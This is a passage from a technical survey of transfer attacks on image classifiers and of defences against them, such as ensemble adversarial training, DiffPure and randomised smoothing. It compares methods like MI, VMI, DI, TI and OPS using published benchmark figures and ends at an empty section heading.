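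*Ensemble Adversarial Training* examined an Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet in this way, and an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with the same method. The training attack was a version of FGSM that steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates in percent at a budget of 16/256. In the last column, the white-box attacker uses half of the budget for a random step before computing the gradient.

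| Target | Clean error | White-box, one step | Best transferred one-step attack | White-box, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

The white-box attack does better than any transferred attack against the standard networks, as expected, but the order is reversed against the adversarially trained ones. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the white-box attack has a net effect of 4.6 points, compared with 14.3 for the best transferred attack. Adding a random step, which uses no information about the network, is enough to escape the distorted region and raise the white-box error rate to 64.8%. An attack that takes two ordinary gradient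 steps reaches only 58.3%, so this network's local gradient gave a worse direction than a random choice.

The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the standard Inception v3's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but their direction had changed. The cosine between the one-step perturbation and the perturbation from an iterated attack was 0.13 in the standard network and only 0.02 in the trained one. For roughly 80% of images, a search for adversarial directions aligned with the trained network's gradient found none, while for most of the rest it found at least 90.

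One-step training did remove about a third of the damage from transfer, far less than the white-box test suggested. The best transferred attack has a net effect of 21.8 points on the standard Inception v3 and 14.3 on the trained one.

### Why stronger transfer indicates gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence has made its gradients useless to attackers without removing the errors those gradients would have led to. A transfer attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of it, for a simple reason. Anyone who holds the target's weights can ignore them, build a surrogate and run the transfer attack. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best transfer attack. If the measured results are the other way round, then

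$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\ge\; L(x+\delta_{\text{transfer}}) \;>\; L(x+\delta_{\text{white-box}})$$

and the white-box search missed a perturbation that was available to it. The first-order formula leads to the same conclusion, because the white-box step already achieves the largest rise that the formula allows. If a borrowed perturbation does better, the target's loss is not close to a straight line over the budget.

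The test can miss masked gradients, because a defence that has them may still resist the particular transferred images someone tried, as the distilled network did when $\kappa$ was too small. A reversal may also only mean that the white-box attacker stopped after too few steps, so it makes sense to strengthen that attack before concluding that the defence masks its gradients.

### Ensemble adversarial training

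*Ensemble Adversarial Training* remedies this by using other networks to make some of the adversarial training images. In each training batch, one-step adversarial images replace half of the originals. The gradients used to make them come sometimes from the network being trained and sometimes from a fixed, previously trained network. Training doesn't change the fixed network, so the new network can't weaken the images made with it by distorting its own gradients.

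The experiment produced three ImageNet classifiers, which later papers usually call Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. The study tested them with 20 attacks, transferring five kinds from each of three networks not used in training and from those three combined. The table gives the worst of the 20 results, in percent, and its net effect in percentage points.

| Network | Fixed networks used in training | Clean error | Worst transferred attack | Net effect |
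|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | none | 22.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step training | none | 22.0 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 34.0 | 10.4 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | The same two, Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.2 | 33.4 | 9.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | none | 19.6 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | none | 19.8 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
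| IncRes-v2ens | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 6.8 |

Ensemble training roughly halves the net effect of transfer compared with one-step training. A third fixed source barely helped Inc-v3ens4, so most of the benefit comes from using gradients that the network can't influence, and the variety of sources adds little. Masking also decreased. The one-step attack reached only 7% of the iterated attack's loss on the one-step-trained Inception v3, but 13% and 18% on the two ensemble-trained versions, compared with 19% on the standard network.

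These three networks became the usual "adversarially trained" targets in papers on transfer, but they are quite unlike networks trained with PGD. PGD training has to keep the loss low for all perturbations within the allowed size, whereas ensemble training only has to keep it low on single-step adversarial images from a few source models. An attacker with the weights who uses an iterated attack or a random first step does about as well against the ensemble-trained networks as against the one-step-trained ones.

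The transfer test also used weak attacks by later standards. The most effective of the 20 attacks used FGSM, because plain iterated attacks transferred poorly and the test included neither momentum nor DI, which help them transfer. Later attacks could score much higher on these three targets. By contrast, nearly every attack that Zhao and colleagues ran from a standard surrogate had little or no net effect on networks trained with 30-step PGD. A large gain on Inc-v3ens3 is therefore poor evidence of a gain on a PGD-trained network.

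IncRes-v2ens also served as a baseline in a 2017 competition in which attackers submitted images without querying the defences. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, classifying 95.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 97.9% of clean ones. Its makers then released the weights, and most of the final entries built on it. The winning defence, which cleaned images with a denoising network, averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed each image before passing it to IncRes-v2ens.

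### Resizing, rounding and compression

The simplest test-time defences apply a fixed or random operation to the image without changing the classifier. Random resizing and padding enlarges the image by a random amount and surrounds it with a border of zeros. This shifts the perturbation relative to the network's filters, and the interpolation used in resizing blends the changes to neighbouring pixels. Interpolating halfway between changes of +4 and −4 gives zero, but halfway between two changes of +4 it gives +4, so resizing weakens fine patterns more than broad ones.

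Bit reduction rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels. With two bits per colour channel, the permitted values are 0, 85, 170 and 255. A change from 90 to 106 disappears because both values round to 85, but a change from 120 to 136 becomes a jump from 85 to 170. If the values in an image were spread evenly, raising them all by 16 would push about 19% of them over a threshold, each by 85 levels, and the average rise would still be about 16. Rounding therefore makes the perturbation uneven but doesn't shrink it on average. It does remove the gradient, since a rounded value doesn't respond to a very small change, but an attacker who uses a surrogate doesn't need the defended model's gradient.

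JPEG compression applies the discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the amount of each wave, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. In the earlier four-pixel example on a flat grey background, suppose it rounds the slow wave $k = 1$ to multiples of 5 and the fast wave $k = 3$ to multiples of 30. The main part of the perturbation +4, +4, −4, −4 is 10.5 of the slow wave, which rounds to 10, so nearly all of it remains. The main part of +4, −4, +4, −4 is 10.5 of the fast wave, which rounds to 0.

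Zhao and colleagues tested bit reduction, random resizing and padding, and pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, plain PGD had a success rate of 98% to 100% against all three, compared with 79.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121. A possible explanation is that the three defences protected the same ResNet-50 that was used to build the adversarial images. If so, the results show that these defences fail to destroy a perturbation made for the network they protect, but they provide little evidence about transfer between different networks.

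### Purification networks and smoothing

Purifiers replace the fixed operation with a trained network. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to remove perturbations by comparing the cleaned image with the original at an intermediate layer of a classifier, rather than pixel by pixel. Errors left by a denoiser can look negligible in the pixels and still disturb the classifier. The neural representation purifier (NRP) compares both pixels and features. It is trained on images from attacks that disrupt a network's features, so it depends less on any particular classifier's labels.

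DiffPure never trains on adversarial images. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first add noise to the attacked image:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\; x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-a}\; n$$

Here $n$ is random Gaussian noise, and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. They prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never become easier to tell apart as the noise grows. Too much noise would also erase the object, so the method needs a moderate amount.

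For ImageNet, with the usual noise schedule, that setting gives an $a$ of about 0.79. On a scale of 0 to 255, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 59 levels, while a perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to 14. A change to a single pixel is lost in the noise. But averaged over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 5.9, so a change of 14 levels in the same direction across the patch still stands out. The diffusion model was trained on photographs, which contain broad changes of shade but hardly ever alternate from pixel to pixel. It is therefore likely to restore the broad change as part of the picture, but not the alternation.

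Randomised smoothing adds noise too, but takes a vote over many noisy copies instead of removing it. The classifier is usually one trained on noisy images, which presumably also discourages it from relying on faint patterns. Smoothing comes with a guarantee that the label can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16. Full perturbations at 4/255 and 16/255, with $\ell_2$ sizes of about 6 and 24, are far outside the guarantee. Any resistance at these budgets is a matter for experiment. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gradient-based attacks score between 26.2% and 43.5% on a smoothed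 network whose clean error is not given.

That benchmark appeared in 2026, but its three image-cleaning defences, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, date from 2018 to 2022.

### DiffPure under better white-box attacks

Nie and colleagues claimed that DiffPure was more robust than adversarial training, even against attackers who know the whole defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%.

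An attack that uses DiffPure's own weights must compute a gradient through the entire denoising process, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing the steps by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) argued that numerical errors make this gradient unreliable. They instead approximated the defence by a process with fewer denoising steps and computed its gradient directly, averaging over 20 random draws of the noise. The table gives DiffPure's remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

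| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradient that bypasses the purifier (BPDA) | 81.5% |
| PGD with the adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack with direct gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with direct gradients | 46.8% |

The defence is the same in all four rows, and only the attacker's gradients and search method differ. The last figure is well below the 65.2% of the adversarially trained network. GDMP, a related purifier that also guides the denoising with the input image, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduces another attack on diffusion purifiers and gives three reasons why earlier automated attacks failed against them: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use, and randomness. All three make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them.

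In the original paper, when Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent deterministic one, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. Given Lee and Kim's results, the higher accuracy with randomness was probably due in part to a weaker attack. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that newer purifiers with guided denoising still lack a basic evaluation.

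None of this settles how well DiffPure resists a transferred perturbation, which depends on whether the noising and denoising remove that particular perturbation. The quality of the purifier's gradients is irrelevant because the attacker computes the perturbation without using them.

### Which perturbations the purifiers remove

Zhao and colleagues found that NRP and DiffPure fail on nearly opposite sets of attacks. The table compares PGD with three attacks that train a network to generate perturbations (GAP, BIA and CDA). Scores are in percent at 16/255, and net effects are in percentage points.

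| Attack | NRP score | NRP net effect | DiffPure score | DiffPure net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 78.9 | 69.1 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| GAP | 2.0 | −7.8 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| BIA | 2.6 | −7.2 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| CDA | 3.9 | −5.9 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

They attribute this to each purifier handling the kind of perturbation it was built for. NRP is trained on images with broad, structured perturbations similar to those from generators, so it removes these but misses PGD's fine-grained ones. DiffPure adds fine-grained noise, which washes out PGD's perturbation but leaves CDA's in place.

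The negative figures for NRP fit this account well. The purifier makes more mistakes on clean images than on images attacked by a generator, perhaps because it subtracts a perturbation of the expected kind whether or not the image contains one.

It is less clear why CDA succeeds against DiffPure. GAP and BIA also produce structured perturbations, yet DiffPure stops most of them. CDA is a stronger attack on some targets, scoring 82.1% on an undefended vision transformer, compared with 34.8% for GAP and 50.3% for BIA. Its success against DiffPure may therefore owe as much to strength as to breadth. Of the 24 attacks evaluated, only CDA and two that use adversarially trained surrogates score above 40% on DiffPure.

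Zhao and colleagues say that DiffPure gives a false sense of security because perturbations within its claimed bounds defeat it. This criticism is too harsh for ImageNet, where Nie and colleagues made their claim for DiffPure at 4/255, a quarter of the budget used here, and chose the amount of noise in the defence for that smaller budget.

Wang and colleagues do not reproduce the contrast. In their benchmark, CDA (listed as CDTP) scores 70.8% on NRP and only 32.5% on DiffPure. Plain I-FGSM scores 42.3% and 8.7% on the same defences, so CDA adds 28.5 points on NRP and 23.8 on DiffPure. The two evaluations may have used different versions of the purifier, different classifiers behind it or different generators, but the results don't show which of these matters. In both evaluations, CDA gets through DiffPure far more often than a plain iterated attack does. Because the results conflict completely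 on whether NRP stops CDA, that part of the finding should be given little weight until someone repeats it.

### Resisting transfer without becoming robust

A defender can also try to stop only transfer attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) lowered the learning rate and adjusted other ordinary training settings to make the target's loss less smooth and its gradients less like a surrogate's. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, once by transfer from ten surrogates and once with 500 queries per image. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns show how often the network's label stayed the same under attack.

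| Network | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate of 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Best combination of settings | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| JPEG compression | 85 | 35 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Lowering the learning rate alone stops about half of the transferred attacks but makes the network more vulnerable to query-based attacks. We would expect this if the adversarial examples still exist and have only moved away from where the surrogates' gradients point. JPEG compression is less effective than the tuned settings against transferred attacks and no better against query-based ones. Adversarial training is much more effective than either defence against both kinds of attack, with about the same clean accuracy.

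Zimmer and Karame support the method with an upper bound on transfer, but the bound doesn't fully support the conclusion they draw from it. If gradient similarity stays fixed, the bound becomes looser as the target becomes less smooth, so the protection has to come from the drop in similarity. The loss of clean accuracy is also much larger on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cut it from 69% to 47% while raising survival under transfer from 11% to 20%.

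## Changing the attack's gradient steps and input images

Most attempts to improve transfer keep an ordinary surrogate and change either the attack's gradient steps or the image from which it computes each gradient. Both changes aim to keep an iterated attack from overfitting its surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fools its own surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for one-step FGSM. But FGSM does better on each of the other twelve targets. For example, it fools VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and Swin on 19.4%, compared with 36.5% and 15.7% for I-FGSM.

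*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares poor transfer to overfitting. An adversarial image that fits one network too closely does badly on other networks, just as a network that fits its training images too closely does badly on new images.

Overfitting is probably only part of the reason, because the one-step attack also makes a larger disturbance within the same limit. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 levels, while I-FGSM moves a value back and forth whenever its gradient changes sign. The image-quality figures that Zhao and colleagues published for PGD, which takes the same kind of steps, imply a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 10 levels. Extra steps also don't always hurt. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks which transform the input kept improving past ten steps, while attacks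 with momentum had leveled off by then.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM, or MI for short, adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and moves in the direction of the total:

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla \hat L(x_k)}{\|\nabla \hat L(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\Big\}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the surrogate's loss and $m_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, so old gradients do not decay. Dividing each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm gives every step's gradient the same total weight, however steep the loss is at that point.

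Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel value, in arbitrary units, is +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so the value ends where it started. MI uses the running total, which is +3, +2, +4 and +3, so it moves the value up all four times. With steps of 1.6 levels, the value ends 6.4 levels higher.

In the example, momentum overrides brief reversals, which may come from local irregularities in the surrogate's loss, and uses more of the budget. The same calculation from image quality gives a typical change of about 14.6 levels for Zhao and colleagues' MI images, almost 50% larger than for PGD. But size alone doesn't determine transfer. Their DI images have a typical change of about 10.2 levels and fool DenseNet-121 99.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the MI images.

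In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum adds 21.4 points on VGG-16 and 12.4 on Swin, but only 0.9 on the adversarially trained network.

Other work tries to fix MI's flaws as an optimiser. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that MI may fail to converge, and proves that a replacement called AdaMI achieves optimal convergence on convex problems. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Poor convergence is also probably not what limits transfer. AdaMSI-FGM, an earlier method with the same aim, averages 39.9% over all the benchmark's models, compared with 38.3% for MI, and does slightly worse than MI on the purifier HGD.

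### Averaging gradients around the image

Variance tuning replaces the gradient at a single point with information from its surroundings. The attack adds random noise $u$ to the current image several times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy, and takes the difference between their mean and the ordinary gradient:

$$V(x_k) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla \hat L(x_k + u)\big] - \nabla \hat L(x_k)$$

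VMI-FGSM (VMI) adds $V(x_k)$ to the gradient in the momentum formula. As Wang and colleagues write the attack, the ordinary gradient then cancels:

$$\nabla \hat L(x_k) + V(x_k) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla \hat L(x_k + u)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\hat L(x_k + u)\big]$$

VMI is therefore MI run on a blurred version of the surrogate's loss. Small bumps in the loss average out, while slopes that extend across the whole neighbourhood remain. The neighbourhood is wide. In the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, the noise can reach 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels at a budget of 16. For this reason, they class variance tuning as a change to the input, though it is equally reasonable to call it a change to the gradient.

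VMI scores 53.5% on Swin, nearly twice MI's score, and 47.5% on HGD, where MI scores 17.9%. On the adversarially trained network, VMI scores 1.3 points higher than MI.

### Looking for flat maxima

Several later attacks look for an adversarial image where the surrogate's loss is high and stays high nearby. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 5 that falls to 1 a short distance away, and a broad peak of height 4 that falls only to 3.5 over the same distance. If the target's peaks are shifted slightly from the surrogate's, an image on the narrow peak may have a loss of only 1 on the target, while an image on the broad peak still has a loss of 3.5.

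Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) writes this as a max–min problem, in which the attacker wants the image whose worst neighbour still has a high loss:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le r}\; \hat L(x' + n)$$

MEF (maximin expected flatness) is also a max–min attack. It samples points to approximate the worst neighbourhoods and saves computation by reusing gradients from the outer problem to solve the inner one.

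PGN (penalising gradient norm) instead favours images where the slope is small. In its simplest form, such an attack maximises

$$\hat L(x') - \lambda\, \|\nabla \hat L(x')\|_2$$

The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which has about 23 billion entries for a 224-by-224 colour image. But the attack only needs the product of $H$ with the unit vector $v = \nabla \hat L(x') / \|\nabla \hat L(x')\|_2$, and the difference between two gradients approximates it:

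$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla \hat L(x') - \nabla \hat L(x' - \beta v)}{\beta}$$

Substituting this into the gradient of the whole objective gives

$$\nabla \hat L(x') - \lambda H v \;\approx\; \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big) \nabla \hat L(x') + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, \nabla \hat L(x' - \beta v)$$

The penalty amounts to averaging two gradients, one at the current image and one a short distance $\beta$ downhill, so in practice the search for flatness is close to the averaging in VMI.

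### Changing the input image

Gu and colleagues give a general form for attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[\hat L(T(x+\delta))\big]$$

$T$ is a random transformation that should leave the correct label unchanged. The perturbation has to raise the surrogate's loss on many transformed versions of the image, so it can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The attacker submits $x+\delta$ without the transformation.

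With the usual settings, DI resizes and pads the image at 70% of steps and leaves it unchanged at the rest. SI, for scale invariance, divides all the pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and averages the gradients from the resulting copies. Dividing the values dims the image, which rarely changes what it shows but also makes the perturbation fainter.

Admix adds a photograph from another class to the input image, typically at 20% strength, and keeps the original label in the loss. The spectrum simulation method (SSM) adds Gaussian noise to the image, takes the discrete cosine transform, multiplies the frequency coefficients by random factors, and converts the result back into an image. Each copy made this way has a slightly different balance of broad shapes and fine detail, which imitates networks that rely on different frequencies.

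### Translation and the attention-region argument

The translation-invariant attack (TI) came from an attempt to explain why defences resist transferred adversarial examples. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) compared heat maps of the image regions that support a network's prediction. Three standard networks had similar maps, while four defended models had different ones. Dong and colleagues attributed the difference to the defences' training data, or to the transformations that some defences apply before classifying. They argued that a perturbation built for one image on a standard surrogate depends on the regions that surrogate uses, and so has little effect on a model that relies on others.

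Their remedy was to optimise the perturbation over many shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \hat L\big(T_{ij}(x')\big)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and larger shifts get smaller weights $w_{ij}$. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction make 225 copies, which would be slow. Dong and colleagues therefore assumed that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is almost the same as at the original. The attack then computes one gradient, shifts it in all 225 ways and averages the results, which is the same as blurring it with a kernel $W$:

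$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla \hat L(x_k)\big)\Big\}$$

The justification for the shortcut is weak. Dong and colleagues argue that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears, and they confirm that the loss changes little under small shifts. But if the loss didn't change at all, the gradient would move with the image, so shifting each gradient back would recover the original and averaging them would add no blur. Stable loss values therefore don't support the assumption about gradients. TI is easier to understand as a filter that removes fine detail from the perturbation.

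The blur worked well against the defences of the time. Dong and colleagues attacked eight of them at a budget of 16/255: the three ensemble-trained networks, HGD, and four methods that transform or clean the image, including JPEG compression. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding the blur to FGSM raised the error rate on HGD from 2.1% to 18.4%. Adding it to DI with momentum raised the average over all eight defences from about 20% to 41%. Their best-known figure, an average of 82%, comes from attacking four surrogates at once. The same four surrogates gave 62% without the blur, so the blur added about 20 points with either one surrogate or four, and the extra surrogates added about 40.

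None of the eight defences used adversarial training with PGD. The best amount of blur also depended on the target. The attack's success rate against the defences rose until the kernel reached 15 by 15 pixels, but Dong and colleagues used a 7-by-7 kernel for standard targets. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence therefore has to guess which size to use.

### One benchmark for all the attacks

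The table gives results, in percent, from Wang and colleagues for untargeted attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 at 16/255. RS is randomised smoothing and AT is the adversarially trained network. AT's clean error is unknown, so only differences within its column are informative. All the input changes are used together with MI.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | RS | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
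| FGSM | 54.6 | 19.4 | 8.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 26.8 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| MI | 57.9 | 28.1 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 |
| VMI | 70.8 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| DI | 71.0 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 19.9 | 28.8 | 41.4 |
| TI | 57.9 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 41.7 |
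| SI | 70.2 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 40.8 |
| Admix | 79.9 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| SSM | 88.8 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 46.0 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

Replacing I-FGSM with MEF raises the attack success rate on HGD from 5.9% to 86.7%, but on AT only from 39.7% to 47.6%. This reduces the number of correctly classified images by 86% on HGD and 13% on AT. The success rates on HGD follow those on Swin quite closely, as might be expected, since HGD purifies the image and then passes it to a classifier without adversarial training.

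MEF also beats PGN on every undefended network, but PGN does slightly better on AT, RS and DiffPure, by at most 14 images in a thousand. Still, an attack that does better on undefended networks does not reliably do better on these defences.

TI is 12 to 26 points worse than DI on all seven undefended targets, 16.6 points worse on HGD and 1.7 points worse on NRP. It is better on the other three defences, by 12.4 points on DiffPure, 3.7 on RS and 0.3 on AT. The 0.3-point difference could be chance, but TI probably does do better than DI on adversarially trained models, since in RobustBlack, at the same budget, it led DI by 18.0% to 13.1% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

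That pattern fits the frequency explanation better than the attention-region argument. Blurring the gradient leaves a broad perturbation that survives DiffPure's noise and denoising, but removes the fine detail that easily fools standard networks. The TI settings listed in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation include random shifts of up to two pixels but no blurring kernel. In that form, TI performs much like DI, scoring 96.9% on DenseNet-121 and 16.1% on DiffPure, compared with 99.0% and 16.1% for DI. Moving the image therefore seems to help mainly against standard networks, and TI's advantage on defences appears to come from the blur.

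The heat maps may still show a real difference between standard and defended models, but TI's success is poor evidence for that explanation. Neither form of the attack raises the success rate much against an adversarially trained network.

### OPS, the partial exception

OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) reaches a 60.9% success rate on AT, while no other attack in the benchmark that changes only the gradient steps or the input exceeds 50.5%. OPS causes AT to misclassify about 35% of the images that it classifies correctly under I-FGSM.

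Guo and colleagues designed OPS as a way of attacking many models while owning only one. Transforming the image before it enters the surrogate is equivalent to attacking a new model, made of the transformation and the surrogate together. Adding a fixed random perturbation to the input creates a new model too. At each step, OPS draws $N_e$ random perturbations $u$ and, for each of them, $N_p$ transformations $T$. It then averages all the gradients with the ordinary one:

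$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\Big[\nabla \hat L(x_k) + \sum_{u} \sum_{T} \nabla \hat L\big(T(x_k + u)\big)\Big]$$

The average goes into the usual momentum formula. The transformations, applied in chains of up to four, include the resizing from DI, the scaling from SI and common data augmentations. The random perturbations can be up to three times the budget, or 48 levels. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a variant that keeps this average but replaces the sign function with multipliers, one per pixel value, that never increase during the attack.

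An OPS run of $K$ steps needs $K(N_e N_p + 1)$ gradients for each image, while MI needs $K$. With ten steps, that is 260 gradients for the default version of OPS and 10 for MI. Guo and colleagues tested three settings with a ResNet-18 surrogate at 16/255. Two of their targets are ResNet-50s trained with the same fast form of adversarial training as the benchmark's AT. They are labelled 2px and 4px, presumably for training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Scores are in percent.

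| Samples per step | Gradients per image | Vision transformer | HGD | Fast AT, 2px | Fast AT, 4px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 260 | 58.7 | 90.6 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3 | 97.8 | 61.2 | 52.2 |

On the same two adversarially trained networks, VMI scores 31.0% and 35.6%. The largest version of OPS gains 30.2 points over VMI on the 2px network and 16.6 on the 4px one. Clean error can't explain the difference between these gains, because it adds equally to both attacks' scores on a given network. If the labels do mean training budgets, doubling the budget roughly halves OPS's gain. The attack's budget is also several times the one used to train either network. A network trained with many PGD steps at 8/255 would be a harder test, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report results on one.

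Wang and colleagues don't state how many samples they needed to get their 60.9% figure. Their targeted results for OPS look doubtful, but the untargeted figure is consistent with what Guo and colleagues got using the same public attack code.

The theory behind OPS doesn't explain why it does better on robust targets. Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss on clean images, and infer that any good target is close to the surrogate. But two networks with the same average loss, and therefore zero distance, can have unrelated gradients, in which case attacks don't transfer between them. The size of the random perturbations is a more likely explanation. Noise of up to 48 levels hides faint patterns from the surrogate, so the averaged gradient depends more on patterns that remain visible under heavy noise, which a robust network is more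 likely to use. Varying the noise while keeping the transformations fixed could test this.

### Equal copies and equal computing

Comparing two attacks with unequal numbers of copies, a practice Zhao and colleagues objected to, can reverse their ranking. In their tests with an Inception v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, variance tuning, the newer attack, scores 68.6% with 20 copies per step, while DI scores 65.4% with one. When both use 20 copies, DI scores 76.5%, almost eight points higher than variance tuning.

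They then compared five input attacks with equal numbers of copies, and DI did best throughout. With five copies, DI scored 99.0% on DenseNet-121, followed by TI at 96.9%, variance tuning at 95.4%, SI at 93.8% and Admix at 86.7%. Admix, the newest of the five, did worst here, although it is well ahead of DI in the benchmark table.

The benchmark's own results hint that copies matter. DEM, a 2020 attack that averages over several DI-style copies of different sizes, scores 93.1% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on Swin, both higher than Admix's scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask future papers to report how much computation attacks use, but they rank attacks in their own tables without including it.

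Zhao and colleagues explain DI's lead by the diversity of its copies, which they measure by how much a transformation changes the score of the network's top label. DI has by far the highest diversity, at 0.23. TI comes next with 0.0017, then SI with 0.00039 and variance tuning with only 0.000091, while Admix has a negative value, −0.035. Their explanation fits the best and worst attacks but not the ones between them. TI transfers nearly as well as DI with less than a hundredth of its diversity, and variance tuning transfers better than SI despite having less diversity.

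Guo and colleagues found that DI and DEM succeed more often than OPS against a vision transformer when running time is short. They suggest that most of the transformations in OPS are less effective than DI's resizing, which a small sample often misses. With more samples, OPS overtakes both and reaches a higher maximum success rate. The gain levels off at around 20 samples of each kind.

The choice of attack hardly matters against a strongly robust target. In an evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, all five attacks, run with five copies and 50 steps, score between 22.6% and 22.9% on the PGD-trained network, which has a clean error of 22.2%.

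### Does flatness cause transfer?

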